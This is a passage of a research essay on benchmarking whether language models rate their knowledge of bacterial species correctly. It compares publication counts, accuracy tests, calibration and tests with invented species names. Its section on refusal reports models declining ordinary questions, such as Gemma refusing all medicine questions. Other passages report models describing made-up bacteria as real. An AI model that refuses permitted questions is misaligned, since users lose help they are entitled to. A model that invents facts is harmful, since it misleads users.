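| Papers that mention the species | 60 | 2 |
| Citations to those papers | 300 | 6,000 |

Suppose 60 papers describe a soil bacterium's strains, genome and growth, and only two papers are about a hot-spring bacterium. One of those two introduced an enzyme that many laboratories now use, so thousands of later papers cite it without discussing the organism. A model trained on all this text might memorize the famous paper's title and still know little about the bacterium. Publication count is therefore a better measure than citation count of how much a model ought to know about a species.

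### Half of the articles are about ten species

In the preprint *Ten species comprise half of the bacteriology literature, leaving most species unstudied*, Paul Jensen, a biomedical engineer at the University of Michigan, counted the articles that named each of nearly all known bacterial species in the title or abstract. The articles came from PubMed, a free database of biomedical literature, and the species names from release 202 of the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which contained 43,409 species.

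Almost 74% of the species had no article. Among the rest, ten species accounted for half of all articles, and fewer than 1% accounted for more than 90%. *E. coli* alone had over 300,000 articles, or 21% of the total, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *What is a Model Organism?* (2025). The imbalance is growing. Scientists publish 4–5% more papers every year, but they discover species even faster, so the number of papers per studied species fell by 60% between 1990 and 2020.

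The 74% share of species without an article depends heavily on which species are listed. GTDB groups genomes into species by similarity, and many of its species have only a placeholder code because nobody has grown or formally named them. A species with a formal Latin name normally has at least the paper that introduced it. *GTDB release 10* reports that the database now contains 136,646 bacterial species. If none of the added species had an article, the share without one would rise to about 92%, even though biologists would know no less than before.

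A publication count cannot rank species that have no articles. This is a minor problem, because a model with no text about a species to learn from should answer NA, and there is no reason to rank one NA above another.

The number of articles about a species also doesn't measure its importance in nature. *The Prevalence of Species and Strains in the Human Microbiome* (Kraal et al., 2014) compared PubMed article counts with the abundance of bacteria in samples from 100 healthy people. Of the 100 most abundant species, 64 had 100 articles or fewer, and only 11 had more than 1,000. Researchers often choose a species because it causes disease or grows easily in a laboratory. This bias is harmless, and even useful, for judging a model, because the model learns from what people wrote and not from how abundant each species is.

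### Google and PubMed on three species

Kraal and colleagues also give PubMed counts for some famous species, which we can compare with the Google hit counts from the bacterial benchmark and with the shares from Jensen's analysis:

| | Google hits | PubMed articles, April 2012 | Share of articles, Jensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 118 million | 292,086 | 21% |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 70 million | 73,134 | 8.8% |
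| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 34 million | 43,883 | 4.9% |
| Ratio of first to second | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of second to third | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The order is the same in all three columns, so Spearman's rho is 1 for every pair. That is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of three species match one time in six. These are also three of the most studied bacteria, so we can't infer from them whether Google and PubMed agree about obscure ones.

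The ratios differ more. *E. coli* leads *S. aureus* by a factor of 4.0 in the older PubMed counts but only 1.7 in Google. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Kraal and colleagues collected their data more than a decade before the benchmark, and Jensen's more recent ratio of 2.4 is closer to Google's. Naming habits could also contribute. Researchers normally write "*Escherichia coli*" in full at least once in a paper, whereas a web page about food poisoning may use only "*E. coli*". These gaps would not affect a web alignment score, but they would matter to anyone setting a threshold for Extensive.

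The two PubMed columns are also hard to reconcile. If *E. coli* has just over 300,000 articles and these are 21% of the total, then *S. aureus* has about 126,000 and *P. aeruginosa* about 70,000. Their counts would have grown by 72% and 60% since 2012, while that of *E. coli* grew by about 3%. The two searches probably counted *E. coli* differently, for example in how they treated the abbreviation, since research on it is unlikely to have almost stopped. Even with a well-documented database, a count is repeatable only if researchers publish the exact query.

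### Dividing a paper among the things it mentions

A simple publication count gives a species the same credit for a passing mention as for a paper devoted to it. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli*, avoided this in a study of the bacterium's genes. They gave each paper a total credit of 1 and divided it among the genes it mentions, in proportion to the number of mentions. The score of gene $i$ over a set of papers $D$ is

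$$f_i = \sum_{j \in D} \frac{n_{ij}}{n_{\bullet j}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times paper $j$ mentions gene $i$, and $n_{\bullet j}$ is the number of times it mentions any gene. If a paper mentions gene A 15 times, gene B 4 times and gene C once, A gets a credit of 0.75, B gets 0.20 and C gets 0.05. A score of 1 is a "full publication equivalent", the attention of one paper about that gene alone.

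The counting method makes a large difference. By the time a gene reached a score of 100, between 113 and 868 papers had mentioned it. A simple count would rank the gene with 868 papers far above the one with 113, although both had received about the same amount of attention.

Credit was distributed almost as unequally among *E. coli* genes as among species. Of the 4,273 genes in a standard laboratory strain, 342 had scores of at least 100 and received about 65% of the total credit. More than half had scores below 10 and together received less than 4%. A question about "*E. coli*" could concern one of the best-documented genes in biology or one that nobody has studied, which is another reason a single rating for a species can only be a rough summary.

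Fractional counting could be even more useful for species. *Microbial named entity recognition and normalisation for AI-assisted literature review and meta-analysis* used a program to search the full text of 6,927 articles for the names of microbes, including broader groups such as genera. The results sections mentioned a median of 30 different microbes or groups. Few of these would fit in an abstract, so a search of titles and abstracts must miss most of them. A full-text search would find them but would credit each one with a whole paper. With fractional counting, a species that is one of 30 named in a paper gets a credit of about 0.03. Ninety such papers would give it a credit of 3, less than the 5 a species would get from five papers devoted to it alone.

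Names still cause errors. The program that Tantoso and colleagues used found no papers for 176 genes, but a manual search found at least one dedicated paper for 31 of them. The program misses a gene if its dictionary lacks the name, and it can confuse a gene with a strain of the same name. It could read only the abstracts of many papers.

A high score also doesn't always mean researchers have learned a lot about the gene. The highest-scoring gene codes for β-galactosidase, an enzyme that laboratories use as a standard tool, so many papers mention it while studying something else. Tantoso and colleagues also found that the number of papers grew explosively after about 2007, while the discovery of functions for unstudied genes slowed. They read this as a dilution of new content, so twice as many papers may contain much less than twice as much knowledge.

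### Advantages and gaps

The main advantage of bibliographic counts over hit counts is that anyone can check them. A PubMed search specifies which fields to look in, and the database lists the matching records instead of estimating their number from a sample. PubMed's free API allows three searches a second, so counting all 3,884 species in the benchmark would take about 22 minutes.

Each record also has a date, which Kraal and colleagues used to find the decade in which each species first appeared in the literature. For a model whose training text ends in June 2024, one could count only the papers published by then. A species described in 2025 would get a count of zero, which fits the model's correct answer of NA. Google counts can't be reliably limited by date in this way.

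Renamed species need a search that matches either the old or the new name, which finds both sets of papers and counts each paper once.

Other gaps are harder to close. PubMed covers biomedicine best, so it may miss papers on a bacterium that matters mainly to soil scientists or brewers. Research in languages other than English is also easier to miss. A paper counts in full even if it is behind a paywall and the model's training text included only the abstract, or nothing. The count therefore measures the public record more directly than it measures what a model could have learned.

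Publication and citation counts are nearly useless for entities outside science. A village or a basketball league may have thousands of web pages and no papers, so a count of zero does not indicate how much a model should know about it.

Researchers who want a broader count, or who need citations, have to choose another database:

| Database | Coverage | Repeating a count |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science and Scopus | Selected journals, conference papers and books in all fields | Clear queries, but full access needs a subscription |
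| Google Scholar | Also preprints, theses, reports and other documents on the web | Approximate totals and no official interface for programs |
| OpenAlex | Broad, but with fewer books and reports than Google Scholar | Free queries and downloadable copies of the whole database |

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) uses Google Scholar because its wide coverage should be closer to the mix of web text on which models train. That is a good argument if the count is meant to estimate pretraining exposure. But Google Scholar has some of the same weaknesses as Google's hit counts, so OpenAlex would be better for a benchmark that others will repeat. All of these databases add old papers and correct existing records, so a count can change even for a fixed period unless it is taken from a saved copy of the database.

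OpenAlex also has gaps. Smith and colleagues could not confidently match an OpenAlex record to about 10% of the real papers that models had listed, and the unmatched papers were disproportionately obscure. They still consider its ranking of papers by citations reliable.

### Were the ratings in the benchmark too low?

Unlike the web alignment score, publication counts can show whether ratings are too high or too low. One of Template 3's criteria for a rating of Extensive is more than 50 articles. gpt-4 gave that rating to 111 species and gpt-4o-mini gave it to 1,391. Jensen's figures allow a rough check of which model is closer.

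According to the preprint, *Shewanella oneidensis* is the 94th most studied bacterium and has 201 times fewer "citations" than *E. coli*. "Citations" apparently means articles here, so *S. oneidensis* has about 1,500 articles. If the 94th species has 30 times as many articles as the criterion requires, many more than 111 species must meet it. (The preprint places *S. oneidensis* in the top 2.17% of species, but 94 out of 43,409 is 0.22%, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.)

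To estimate how many, suppose that the counts fall along a straight line when we plot rank and count on logarithmic scales. A fall by a factor of 201 over the first 94 ranks gives a slope of

$$\frac{\ln 201}{\ln 94} \approx 1.17$$

The rank at which the count reaches 50 is then

$$94 \times \left(\frac{1500}{50}\right)^{1/1.17} \approx 1{,}700$$

This is probably too high. On the same line, species outside the top 1% would account for about 17% of articles, but Jensen found less than 10%, so the real counts must fall faster further down the ranking. Around a thousand seems more likely. If most of those species are on the benchmark's list, gpt-4o-mini used Extensive about as often as the article criterion requires, and gpt-4 used it far too rarely.

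This doesn't make gpt-4o-mini's ratings better, since it still seems to have chosen many of the wrong species. gpt-4's strictness may also be justified, because few bacteria meet the template's criterion of more than four subspecies. But the estimate suggests that a model can have one of the higher web alignment scores and still use a level only about a ninth as often as one of the prompt's criteria suggests.

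### Do models know more about topics with more papers?

Article counts can describe the literature, but they may or may not predict what a model knows. Most of the recent evidence on whether they do comes from asking models about papers.

Smith and colleagues scored each model's ten references per topic on whether the papers were real and relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. In 37 of the 38 models, references were better for topics with more works, with a median rho of 0.55. Among the 16 models in the main analysis, however, the number of parameters explained 42% of the variation in quality on its own, and the number of works explained only another 18%.

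Even the best model for references, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. A large part of this gap may reflect the task rather than the model's knowledge of the topic, because ten good references are easier to find among a million works than among 32. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that more papers on a topic can repeat the same facts, making them easier to learn, but can also add more facts to learn. A model could therefore know more facts about a popular species than about an obscure one, yet a smaller share of what is known.

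### Do models remember highly cited papers better?

Citation counts should be most useful for predicting whether a model can recall a paper itself, because every citation repeats the paper's authors and title. Niimi tested this by having GPT-4.1 list five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some errors, and 17 were invented.

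For the real papers, Niimi computed how similar each generated reference was to the true one, with 1 meaning nearly identical. Similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Citations correlated well with whether the model got the title right (0.60) but hardly at all with whether it got the year right (0.04). A paper's title appears wherever people discuss the paper, while its exact year may be easy to confuse with those of similar papers.

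A second comparison is less convincing than it looks. Niimi scored invented references 0, partly correct ones 1 and correct ones 2. The more cited half averaged 1.245 and the less cited half 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so all 17 invented references must have been in the less cited half. The reported averages imply that this half would average about 1.09 without them, which would remove most of the difference.

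Niimi also reports that the model recalls papers with more than about 1,250 citations almost word for word. That figure is the citation count of the least cited paper in the group with nearly perfect references. It isn't a safe threshold, since GPT-4.1 made mistakes in the references for papers with 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the second case, it seems to have blended several papers with similar titles. A popular paper can be harder to recall if other popular papers have similar titles.

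In a related result, Smith and colleagues found that the papers larger models recalled correctly tended to have fewer citations. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell by a factor of about 2.2 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Any citation threshold would therefore have to differ between models, just as a threshold for pretraining exposure would.

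In both experiments the models chose which papers to list. A model might know an obscure paper but never suggest it, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely it is to know a paper with, say, 100 citations. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-Metrics* by choosing the papers themselves. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, then compared the scores with the papers' citation counts as of May 2026.

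The relationship was much weaker, with a rho of only 0.15 between citations and the median score over all models. For the model with the highest correlation, the average score rose from 0.32 for papers without citations to 0.42 for those with at least 500. Some of the weakness may come from the test, because the sample question about titles includes the paper's title and a model could answer by copying it. The papers were also new when the models trained, and many may have appeared in the training text only a few times.

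The overall rho of 0.15 may overstate the association. Rho was 0.06 for papers from 2023 and 0.19 for papers from 2024, an average of about 0.09 when weighted by the number of papers. The overall figure is probably higher because older papers have had more time to gather citations and to enter the training text. With 134 papers from 2024, the difference between the years is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it is weak evidence for Shen and colleagues' view that what models know reflects early attention rather than citation counts. They base this view on the higher figure for 2024, since those papers had hardly any citations when training ended.

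Their results also illustrate why citations are a poor measure of knowledge. Questions about authorship best separated highly cited papers from others, which suggests that an author's fame raises both citations and recall. Citations also take years to accumulate, and mathematicians cite far fewer papers than biomedical researchers do. Comparing citation counts for a new species and an old one, or for a soil bacterium and a hospital pathogen, would partly measure differences in age and citation habits.

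Citation counts may not matter if a task doesn't depend on recalling the cited paper. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested eight models on classifying why one paper cites another. The correlation between accuracy and the cited paper's citation count was −0.02 on one dataset and 0.04 on another, which had 11,728 examples. The second correlation was statistically significant only because the dataset was large. The models seem to have relied on patterns in the wording rather than on memory of the cited work.

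None of these experiments tested facts about species. Münch and colleagues already have the models' answers about known traits, so they could add PubMed counts for the same species and test whether accuracy rises with the number of papers. A fractional count from full texts would be a useful second predictor, since a paper devoted to a species is more likely to report its traits than one that only lists its name.

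## Can tests with known answers supply the reference?

Hit counts and article counts are the same for every model, so they can't show which of two models has learned more about a species. A test with known answers can. A researcher asks the model many questions about the entity, marks the answers, and uses the share of right answers as the target for the model's confidence. With $n$ questions about entity $s$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target is

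$$A_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A model that predicts it will answer 70% of questions about *Bacillus subtilis* correctly should get about 70% of them right. A level such as Moderate doesn't specify a percentage, but accuracy should at least be higher for species rated Moderate than for those rated Limited.

### From single questions to entities

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this kind of target for single questions. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in the output. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was 0.67. They then trained the model to predict this share from the question alone and called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

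The predictions of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on new trivia questions but much less useful for other tasks. When it had trained only on trivia, the model gave a higher P(IK) to a trivia question it could answer than to one it couldn't in 86% of comparisons. For story completions, the figure was 61%, and chance would give 50%.

A model could also do well at this by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had trained on different text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

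| Model that answered correctly | Number of questions | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was slightly more confident about the questions it could answer itself. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because it would make both models more confident about the same questions. But the differences are only about 0.06, so each model had limited information about what it in particular knew.

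In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) applied the idea to whole entities. They wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each of 3,472 entities and measured each model's accuracy on each entity. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington. They then trained a probe to predict this accuracy from the model's internal activity as it read the entity's name. For entities not used to train the probe, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

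This comparison probably understates how useful page views are. They vary so much that a few very famous entities can dominate an ordinary correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tested how accurately models wrote biographies. For one model, Vicuna-13B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with raw page views but 0.65 with their logarithm, almost the same as the probe's 0.66. The probe still did better in all the other tests.

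In 2026, Kissling and colleagues compared the confidence of 16 models with their accuracy on 7,731 single facts and found most of the models overconfident. The results depended on the test format, though. When the list of possible answers was longer, the confidence of GPT-style models fell faster than their accuracy, so they looked better calibrated. Kissling and colleagues warn that their error figures are unlikely to apply to questions without a fixed list of answers.

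Measured accuracy also depends on the marking rule. Gottesman and Geva counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer to at least one wording of the question. A stricter rule would lower accuracy for every entity, and most for those the model recalls unreliably. Before comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy, researchers therefore need to decide whether the model must state a fact correctly once or every time to count as knowing it.

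### How many questions does one entity need?

If a model's true accuracy on questions about an entity is $p$, and researchers ask $n$ randomly chosen questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/10} \approx 0.14$, so a model that gets 7 out of 10 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 42% to 98%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes $0.21/0.05^2 = 84$ questions.

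With 5.3 questions, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.20, so many of the accuracies that Gottesman and Geva tried to predict were imprecise. This noise lowers the correlations for the probe and for page views by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which of them is the better predictor.

Asking each question 30 times, as Kadavath and colleagues did, removes most of the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the questions are representative. A model may know the five facts someone happened to ask about and few others.

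The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A bacterium's biosafety level is closely related to whether it causes disease in animals, so asking about both provides less information than asking two unrelated questions. But a microbiologist who needs only ten particular traits can ask about all ten, and then the choice of questions adds no error.

The bacterial benchmark covers ten traits, too few to estimate precisely how much a model knows about one species in general. But researchers can pool species that have the same rating. A hundred species rated Moderate, with ten answers each, provide a thousand answers, which is enough to estimate the accuracy for that rating, though not for any one species.

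### Did the ratings of bacteria predict accuracy?

Münch and colleagues pooled their data in this way. They made the models choose a value for each trait from a fixed list, with no option to decline. They then sorted the answers by the knowledge level that the same model had reported for the species.

They used balanced accuracy, which for a yes-or-no trait is the average of the model's accuracy on species that have the trait and its accuracy on species that lack it. If 95% of species don't cause plant disease, a model that always answers "no" has an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

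| Self-rated level | Balanced accuracy | Share known, if the model guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 72.6% | 45% |
| Moderate | 76.2% | 52% |
| Extensive | 79.7% | 59% |

The last column is a rough conversion that treats every trait as a yes-or-no question. A model that has learned 45% of the answers and guesses the other 55% at random will score $0.45 + 0.55/2 \approx 0.73$.

Münch and colleagues included a model's results for a trait only if each level had at least 30 species with known values. The three averages therefore cover the same models and traits. The upward trend is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$).

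This supports the ratings more directly than the web alignment score does, because the answers come from the model that gave the rating and are graded against an answer key.

The gain is modest, however. Even at Extensive, the balanced error rate is about 20%, compared with 27% at Limited. The results also support only the order of the levels. The prompt doesn't define Extensive as a particular accuracy, so we can't tell from the 79.7% figure whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. To test that, researchers would have to ask the models what percentage of the traits they expect to get right.

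The averages also hide large differences between traits. The table shows what happened when Münch and colleagues kept only the species rated Extensive:

| Trait | Change in balanced accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gram staining | +28.7 (from 69.5% to 98.1%) |
| Causes plant disease | +11.5 (from 79.4% to 90.9%) |
| Biosafety level | +4.3 |
| Lives on or in a host | +3.2 |
| Motility | −0.5 |
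| Tolerates extreme environments | −7.0 |

The improvement for Gram staining may be partly an artefact. Some species are Gram-variable, meaning the stain gives mixed results, and models did poorly on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the three categories, so a model that gets 98% of the positive and negative species right but only 12% of the variable ones scores about 69%. If none of the species rated Extensive is Gram-variable, the average covers only the other two categories and the score rises to 98%, even if the model is no better at either. The accuracy for each category would show whether this happened.

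A rating for a whole species also can't show which traits models predict poorly. Münch and colleagues used the model grok-3-mini to fill gaps in the records of less documented species and kept 1,382 values for species that it rated Extensive. Of these values, 228 were for biofilm formation (whether the bacteria grow in a layer attached to a surface). All the models in the benchmark averaged a balanced accuracy of 53% for that trait, barely better than guessing.

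They checked a sample of the new values against the literature, with help from an AI system that could search the web. Among species rated Extensive, 21 of the 26 values with a clear result were right (81%). This is close to the accuracy on known traits, but with only 26 values the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

The accuracy test leaves out species that a model rated NA. The models had to answer the trait questions for these species too, so Münch and colleagues could add them to the comparison as a fourth row. If the models were as accurate on NA species as on Limited ones, the NA ratings would be overcautious, or the models would be inferring the traits from something other than knowledge of the species.

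### Guessing from the genus

Models could, for example, use the genus, which is the first word of every species name. Suppose 90 of 100 species in a genus can move. A model that has learned this, but nothing about the individual species, can answer "motile" for all 100 and get 90% right.

Whether this counts as knowledge depends on what the rating is about. Someone filling in a table benefits from a right answer however the model reached it. But if the rating is about the species, 90% accuracy would make a correct rating of Limited look too low.

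Guessing from the genus also fails for the species that most need a separate record. In the invented genus, the model gets all ten non-motile species wrong. In the benchmark, claude-3.5-sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi* and *Brucella grignonensis* to biosafety level 3, although their records give level 1. Some well-known *Brucella* species are dangerous pathogens, but biologists moved *B. cytisi* into the genus only recently. Most of the errors that Münch and colleagues found among their newly filled values were about cell shape, where models assumed too readily that a species resembles its relatives.

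Guessing from the genus could also produce part of the link between ratings and accuracy. Models may give higher ratings to species from familiar genera and also guess their traits more accurately, because they have learned more about what is typical of those genera. Comparing species within the same genus would test this. Researchers could also compare each model with a program that always gives the most common value for the genus, and report accuracy separately for the species where that program is wrong.

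### Grouping loss

Suppose a model has 70% confidence in every answer. It gets 90% of questions about famous entities right and 50% of those about obscure ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its expected calibration error is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 20 percentage points on the questions about famous entities and overconfident by 20 on those about obscure ones.

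Statisticians call this problem grouping loss. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured it in language models by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

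Here $S$ is the model's confidence, $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $Q$ is the true probability that the answer is right, and $C$ is the average accuracy of all answers with the same confidence. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over answers.

In the example, $S$ and $C$ are both 0.7, so the calibration loss is zero. $Q$ is 0.9 or 0.5, always 0.2 away from $C$, so the grouping loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The irreducible loss is the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.5 \times 0.5$, which is 0.17. The Brier score is the sum of the three losses, 0.21. A model that gave 90% confidence for famous entities and 50% for obscure ones would score 0.17.

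Chen and colleagues tested language models on questions about people's years of birth, companies' founders and songs' composers. They took about 10,000 facts for each kind of question from YAGO, a database about people, organisations and other entities. The models included Mistral-7B and versions of LLaMA. These are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method works for any model.

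For birth years, Mistral-7B's confidence, measured by how well its repeated answers agreed, was close to its accuracy overall. Calibration was better for more popular people, as measured by the number of Wikipedia pages that link to their articles. It differed more by nationality, from satisfactory for American and French people to very poor for Indian and Chinese people.

The usual way to correct a model's confidence is to learn a single adjustment from test data and apply it to every answer. This can leave the grouping loss unchanged or increase it. For LLaMA-7B's answers about composers, the single adjustment removed almost all of the calibration loss but nearly doubled the estimated grouping loss. Chen and colleagues instead had a program divide the questions into eight groups based on the model's internal activity, and learned a separate adjustment for each group. The estimated grouping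 loss was then about 90% lower than after the single adjustment.

These estimates are lower bounds because comparing groups reveals only the differences between those groups. For example, a model could be equally well calibrated for famous and obscure bacteria and still be overconfident about soil bacteria.

### Using popularity to form the groups

Popularity can therefore be useful in a calibration test without being the standard. Researchers can divide species into bands by hit count or number of articles, then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy within each band. Because the standard is still accuracy, they don't have to assume that a model ought to know more about famous species or rate its knowledge of them Extensive.

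The popularity measure can also be less accurate for this use. If each band covers a tenfold range of hit counts, an error of 50% will leave most species in the right band. Species in the wrong band make the comparison less clear, but they don't change which answers are right.

Bands can also show whether self-ratings contain anything beyond fame. In this invented example, a model rates 2,000 species, and the percentages are its accuracy:

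| | Rated Limited | Rated Extensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 obscure species | 900 species, 50% | 100 species, 50% |
| 1,000 famous species | 100 species, 90% | 900 species, 90% |
| All species | 54% | 86% |

Across all the species, accuracy is 32 points higher for those rated Extensive, but within each band the rating makes no difference. The ratings would therefore help someone who knows nothing else about the species, but not someone who already knows the number of articles. The rise from 72.6% to 79.7% in the bacterial benchmark could have the same explanation. Münch and colleagues could check this, because they have the hit counts, ratings and trait answers for the same species.

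*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) similarly divided questions by popularity. It used a language model to write 5,000 questions from Wikipedia articles and grouped the articles into ten equal bands by how well other pages link to them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more mistakes about the most obscure articles. When Llama-3.1-405B answered, its error rate was about the same in every band, but it refused more of the obscure questions. A single overall error rate would have hidden this difference.

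Bacteria can also be grouped by their branch of the family tree, which may be a better grouping than popularity. Münch and colleagues found that average accuracy for the three largest phyla was within one percentage point of the overall mean. Among 30 orders, which are smaller branches, it ranged from 72% to 92%. Some of that spread may be chance, since an order needed only ten species to be included.

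### Species that do not exist

For invented species, researchers know the correct rating as well as the correct answers. The model has nothing to know, so the rating should be NA. Münch and colleagues made up 200 names, 50 of each of four types:

| Type | Example | What the name might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two English words | "Amber Field" | Nothing about bacteria |
| Two Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina* | A spiral shape, from "spira" |
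| Real genus, invented second word | *Mycobacterium ferrum* | Traits common in *Mycobacterium* |
| Invented genus, real second word | *Temporibacter coli* | A bacterium that lives in the gut |

They gave the names to 57 models, using Template 3, which tells the model to answer NA if it doesn't recognise a species. A rating of Limited, Moderate or Extensive counted as an error. About a third of all answers were errors, and the error rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. With 200 names, gpt-5-nano's 0.5% is one error. gpt-5 made five errors (97.5% accuracy), and a difference of four could easily be chance.

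Some errors are more serious than others. A model that rates *Mycobacterium ferrum* Limited may be drawing on information about the genus, although the instructions still call for NA. That cannot explain a rating of Extensive for "Amber Field". Münch and colleagues take the level into account in a separate score on their website, which gives three points for NA, two for Limited, one for Moderate and none for Extensive. But this is generous to a model that rates all 200 names Limited, since it gets two thirds of the points without identifying any of them as invented.

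Results for the four types should also stay separate. A low error rate for English word pairs might show only that the model can distinguish bacterial names from ordinary English words. Names with a real genus are a harder test, because the model must detect that it has no information about the species itself. They are also closer to the real case of a newly described species in a familiar genus.

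An invented name may already refer to something real. Münch and colleagues checked that theirs were missing from the main databases of bacterial names, but phrases like "Amber Field" probably occur on the web with other meanings. Recombining real names is riskier. Swapping the second words of *Escherichia coli* and *Campylobacter jejuni* produces *Campylobacter coli*, a real species that causes food poisoning. Biologists could also later give an invented name to a new species. If two of the 200 names were real, a model that recognised both would be given an error rate of 1% despite making no mistakes. That would hardly matter for the weakest models, but it could change the ranking of the best ones.

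Another problem is that later models may train on the published names and learn that these species are fake. Bang and colleagues avoid this by generating new names for each test. They recombined words from real names to invent 2,000 names for bacteria, and did the same for animals, plants and medicines. But they checked the bacteria names against only one database, so some could belong to real species missing from it.

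In Bang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o described 91% of the invented bacteria as if they existed, and Claude 3 Sonnet described 94%. One reason for these high rates may be that both words in each name were real. Another is the prompt. Münch and colleagues told their models that a name might not be real and offered NA as an answer, while Bang and colleagues used ordinary requests such as "I want to know more about" the species, which imply that it exists, as most people's questions do. A model that passes the test with an NA option might therefore still invent facts in normal use.

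### Models that refuse too much

A model that answers NA to everything gets a perfect score on invented names. gpt-5-nano had the best score of the 57 models, but it also gave about twice as many NA answers for real species as most other models. Its low error rate could reflect an ability to tell real species from invented ones, a general tendency to answer NA, or both.

Bang and colleagues also measured how often models refused to answer questions based on Wikipedia. The table combines the two tests for five of their 13 models, all released by the end of 2024:

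| Model | Accepted invented bacteria | Accepted invented medicines | Refused Wikipedia questions | Right answers to all Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.8% | 9.2% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 4.3% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 89.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 97.9% | 95.7% | 1.1% | 24.2% |

Llama-3.1-405B was the best of the 13 models at rejecting invented bacteria, but it refused more than half of the Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o accepted most of the invented bacteria but answered the most questions correctly. Ranking the models on either measure alone would be unfair.

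Gemma got a perfect score for medicines because it refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, not because it recognised the fake names. Similarly, the model Mixtral declined to give Chen and colleagues any birth dates for privacy reasons. A benchmark that records every refusal as NA would count these refusals as admissions of ignorance.

To separate caution from knowledge, researchers can mix invented species with real ones they know the model can answer questions about. Suppose model A answers NA for 99% of the invented species and 60% of the real ones, while model B does so for 90% and 5%. Model A makes fewer errors on invented names, but model B is much better at telling the two kinds of species apart, because the gap between its two rates is 85 points, compared with 39 for model A.

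The real species must be ones the model has learned about. If it has learned nothing about an obscure species, NA is the right answer, even though the species exists.

### Does accuracy show what a model ought to know?

Of the five standards that "ought to know" could refer to, a self-rating should be compared with the model's actual knowledge, which accuracy measures. A model that fails every question about a well-documented species surely ought to know more, but that is a complaint about its training. If accuracy is reported alongside calibration, a model that knows little but rates its knowledge correctly won't look like a good one.

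Bang and colleagues in effect use a different standard, which is what a model could have learned from its training data. They assume that models have trained on Wikipedia, so an ideal model should answer all the Wikipedia questions, and they count every refusal as false. This is a reasonable way to judge how well a model learned, but it can penalise a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions and got only about half of the rest right. It would probably have done worse on the ones it refused, so in many of those cases it may have been correct that it didn't know the answer.

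Deciding what counts as knowledge is more difficult. Gottesman and Geva trained a model further on articles about one entity at a time and found that its accuracy on other entities tended to fall. For 85 of those other entities, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's prediction hardly changed. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity from a middle layer to a later one, skipping most of the processing in between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model had apparently kept the information but could no longer state it. Users can't get these facts from the model, so a self-rating should follow the lower figure. A developer might be more interested in the higher one, because it suggests that the model doesn't need to learn the facts again.

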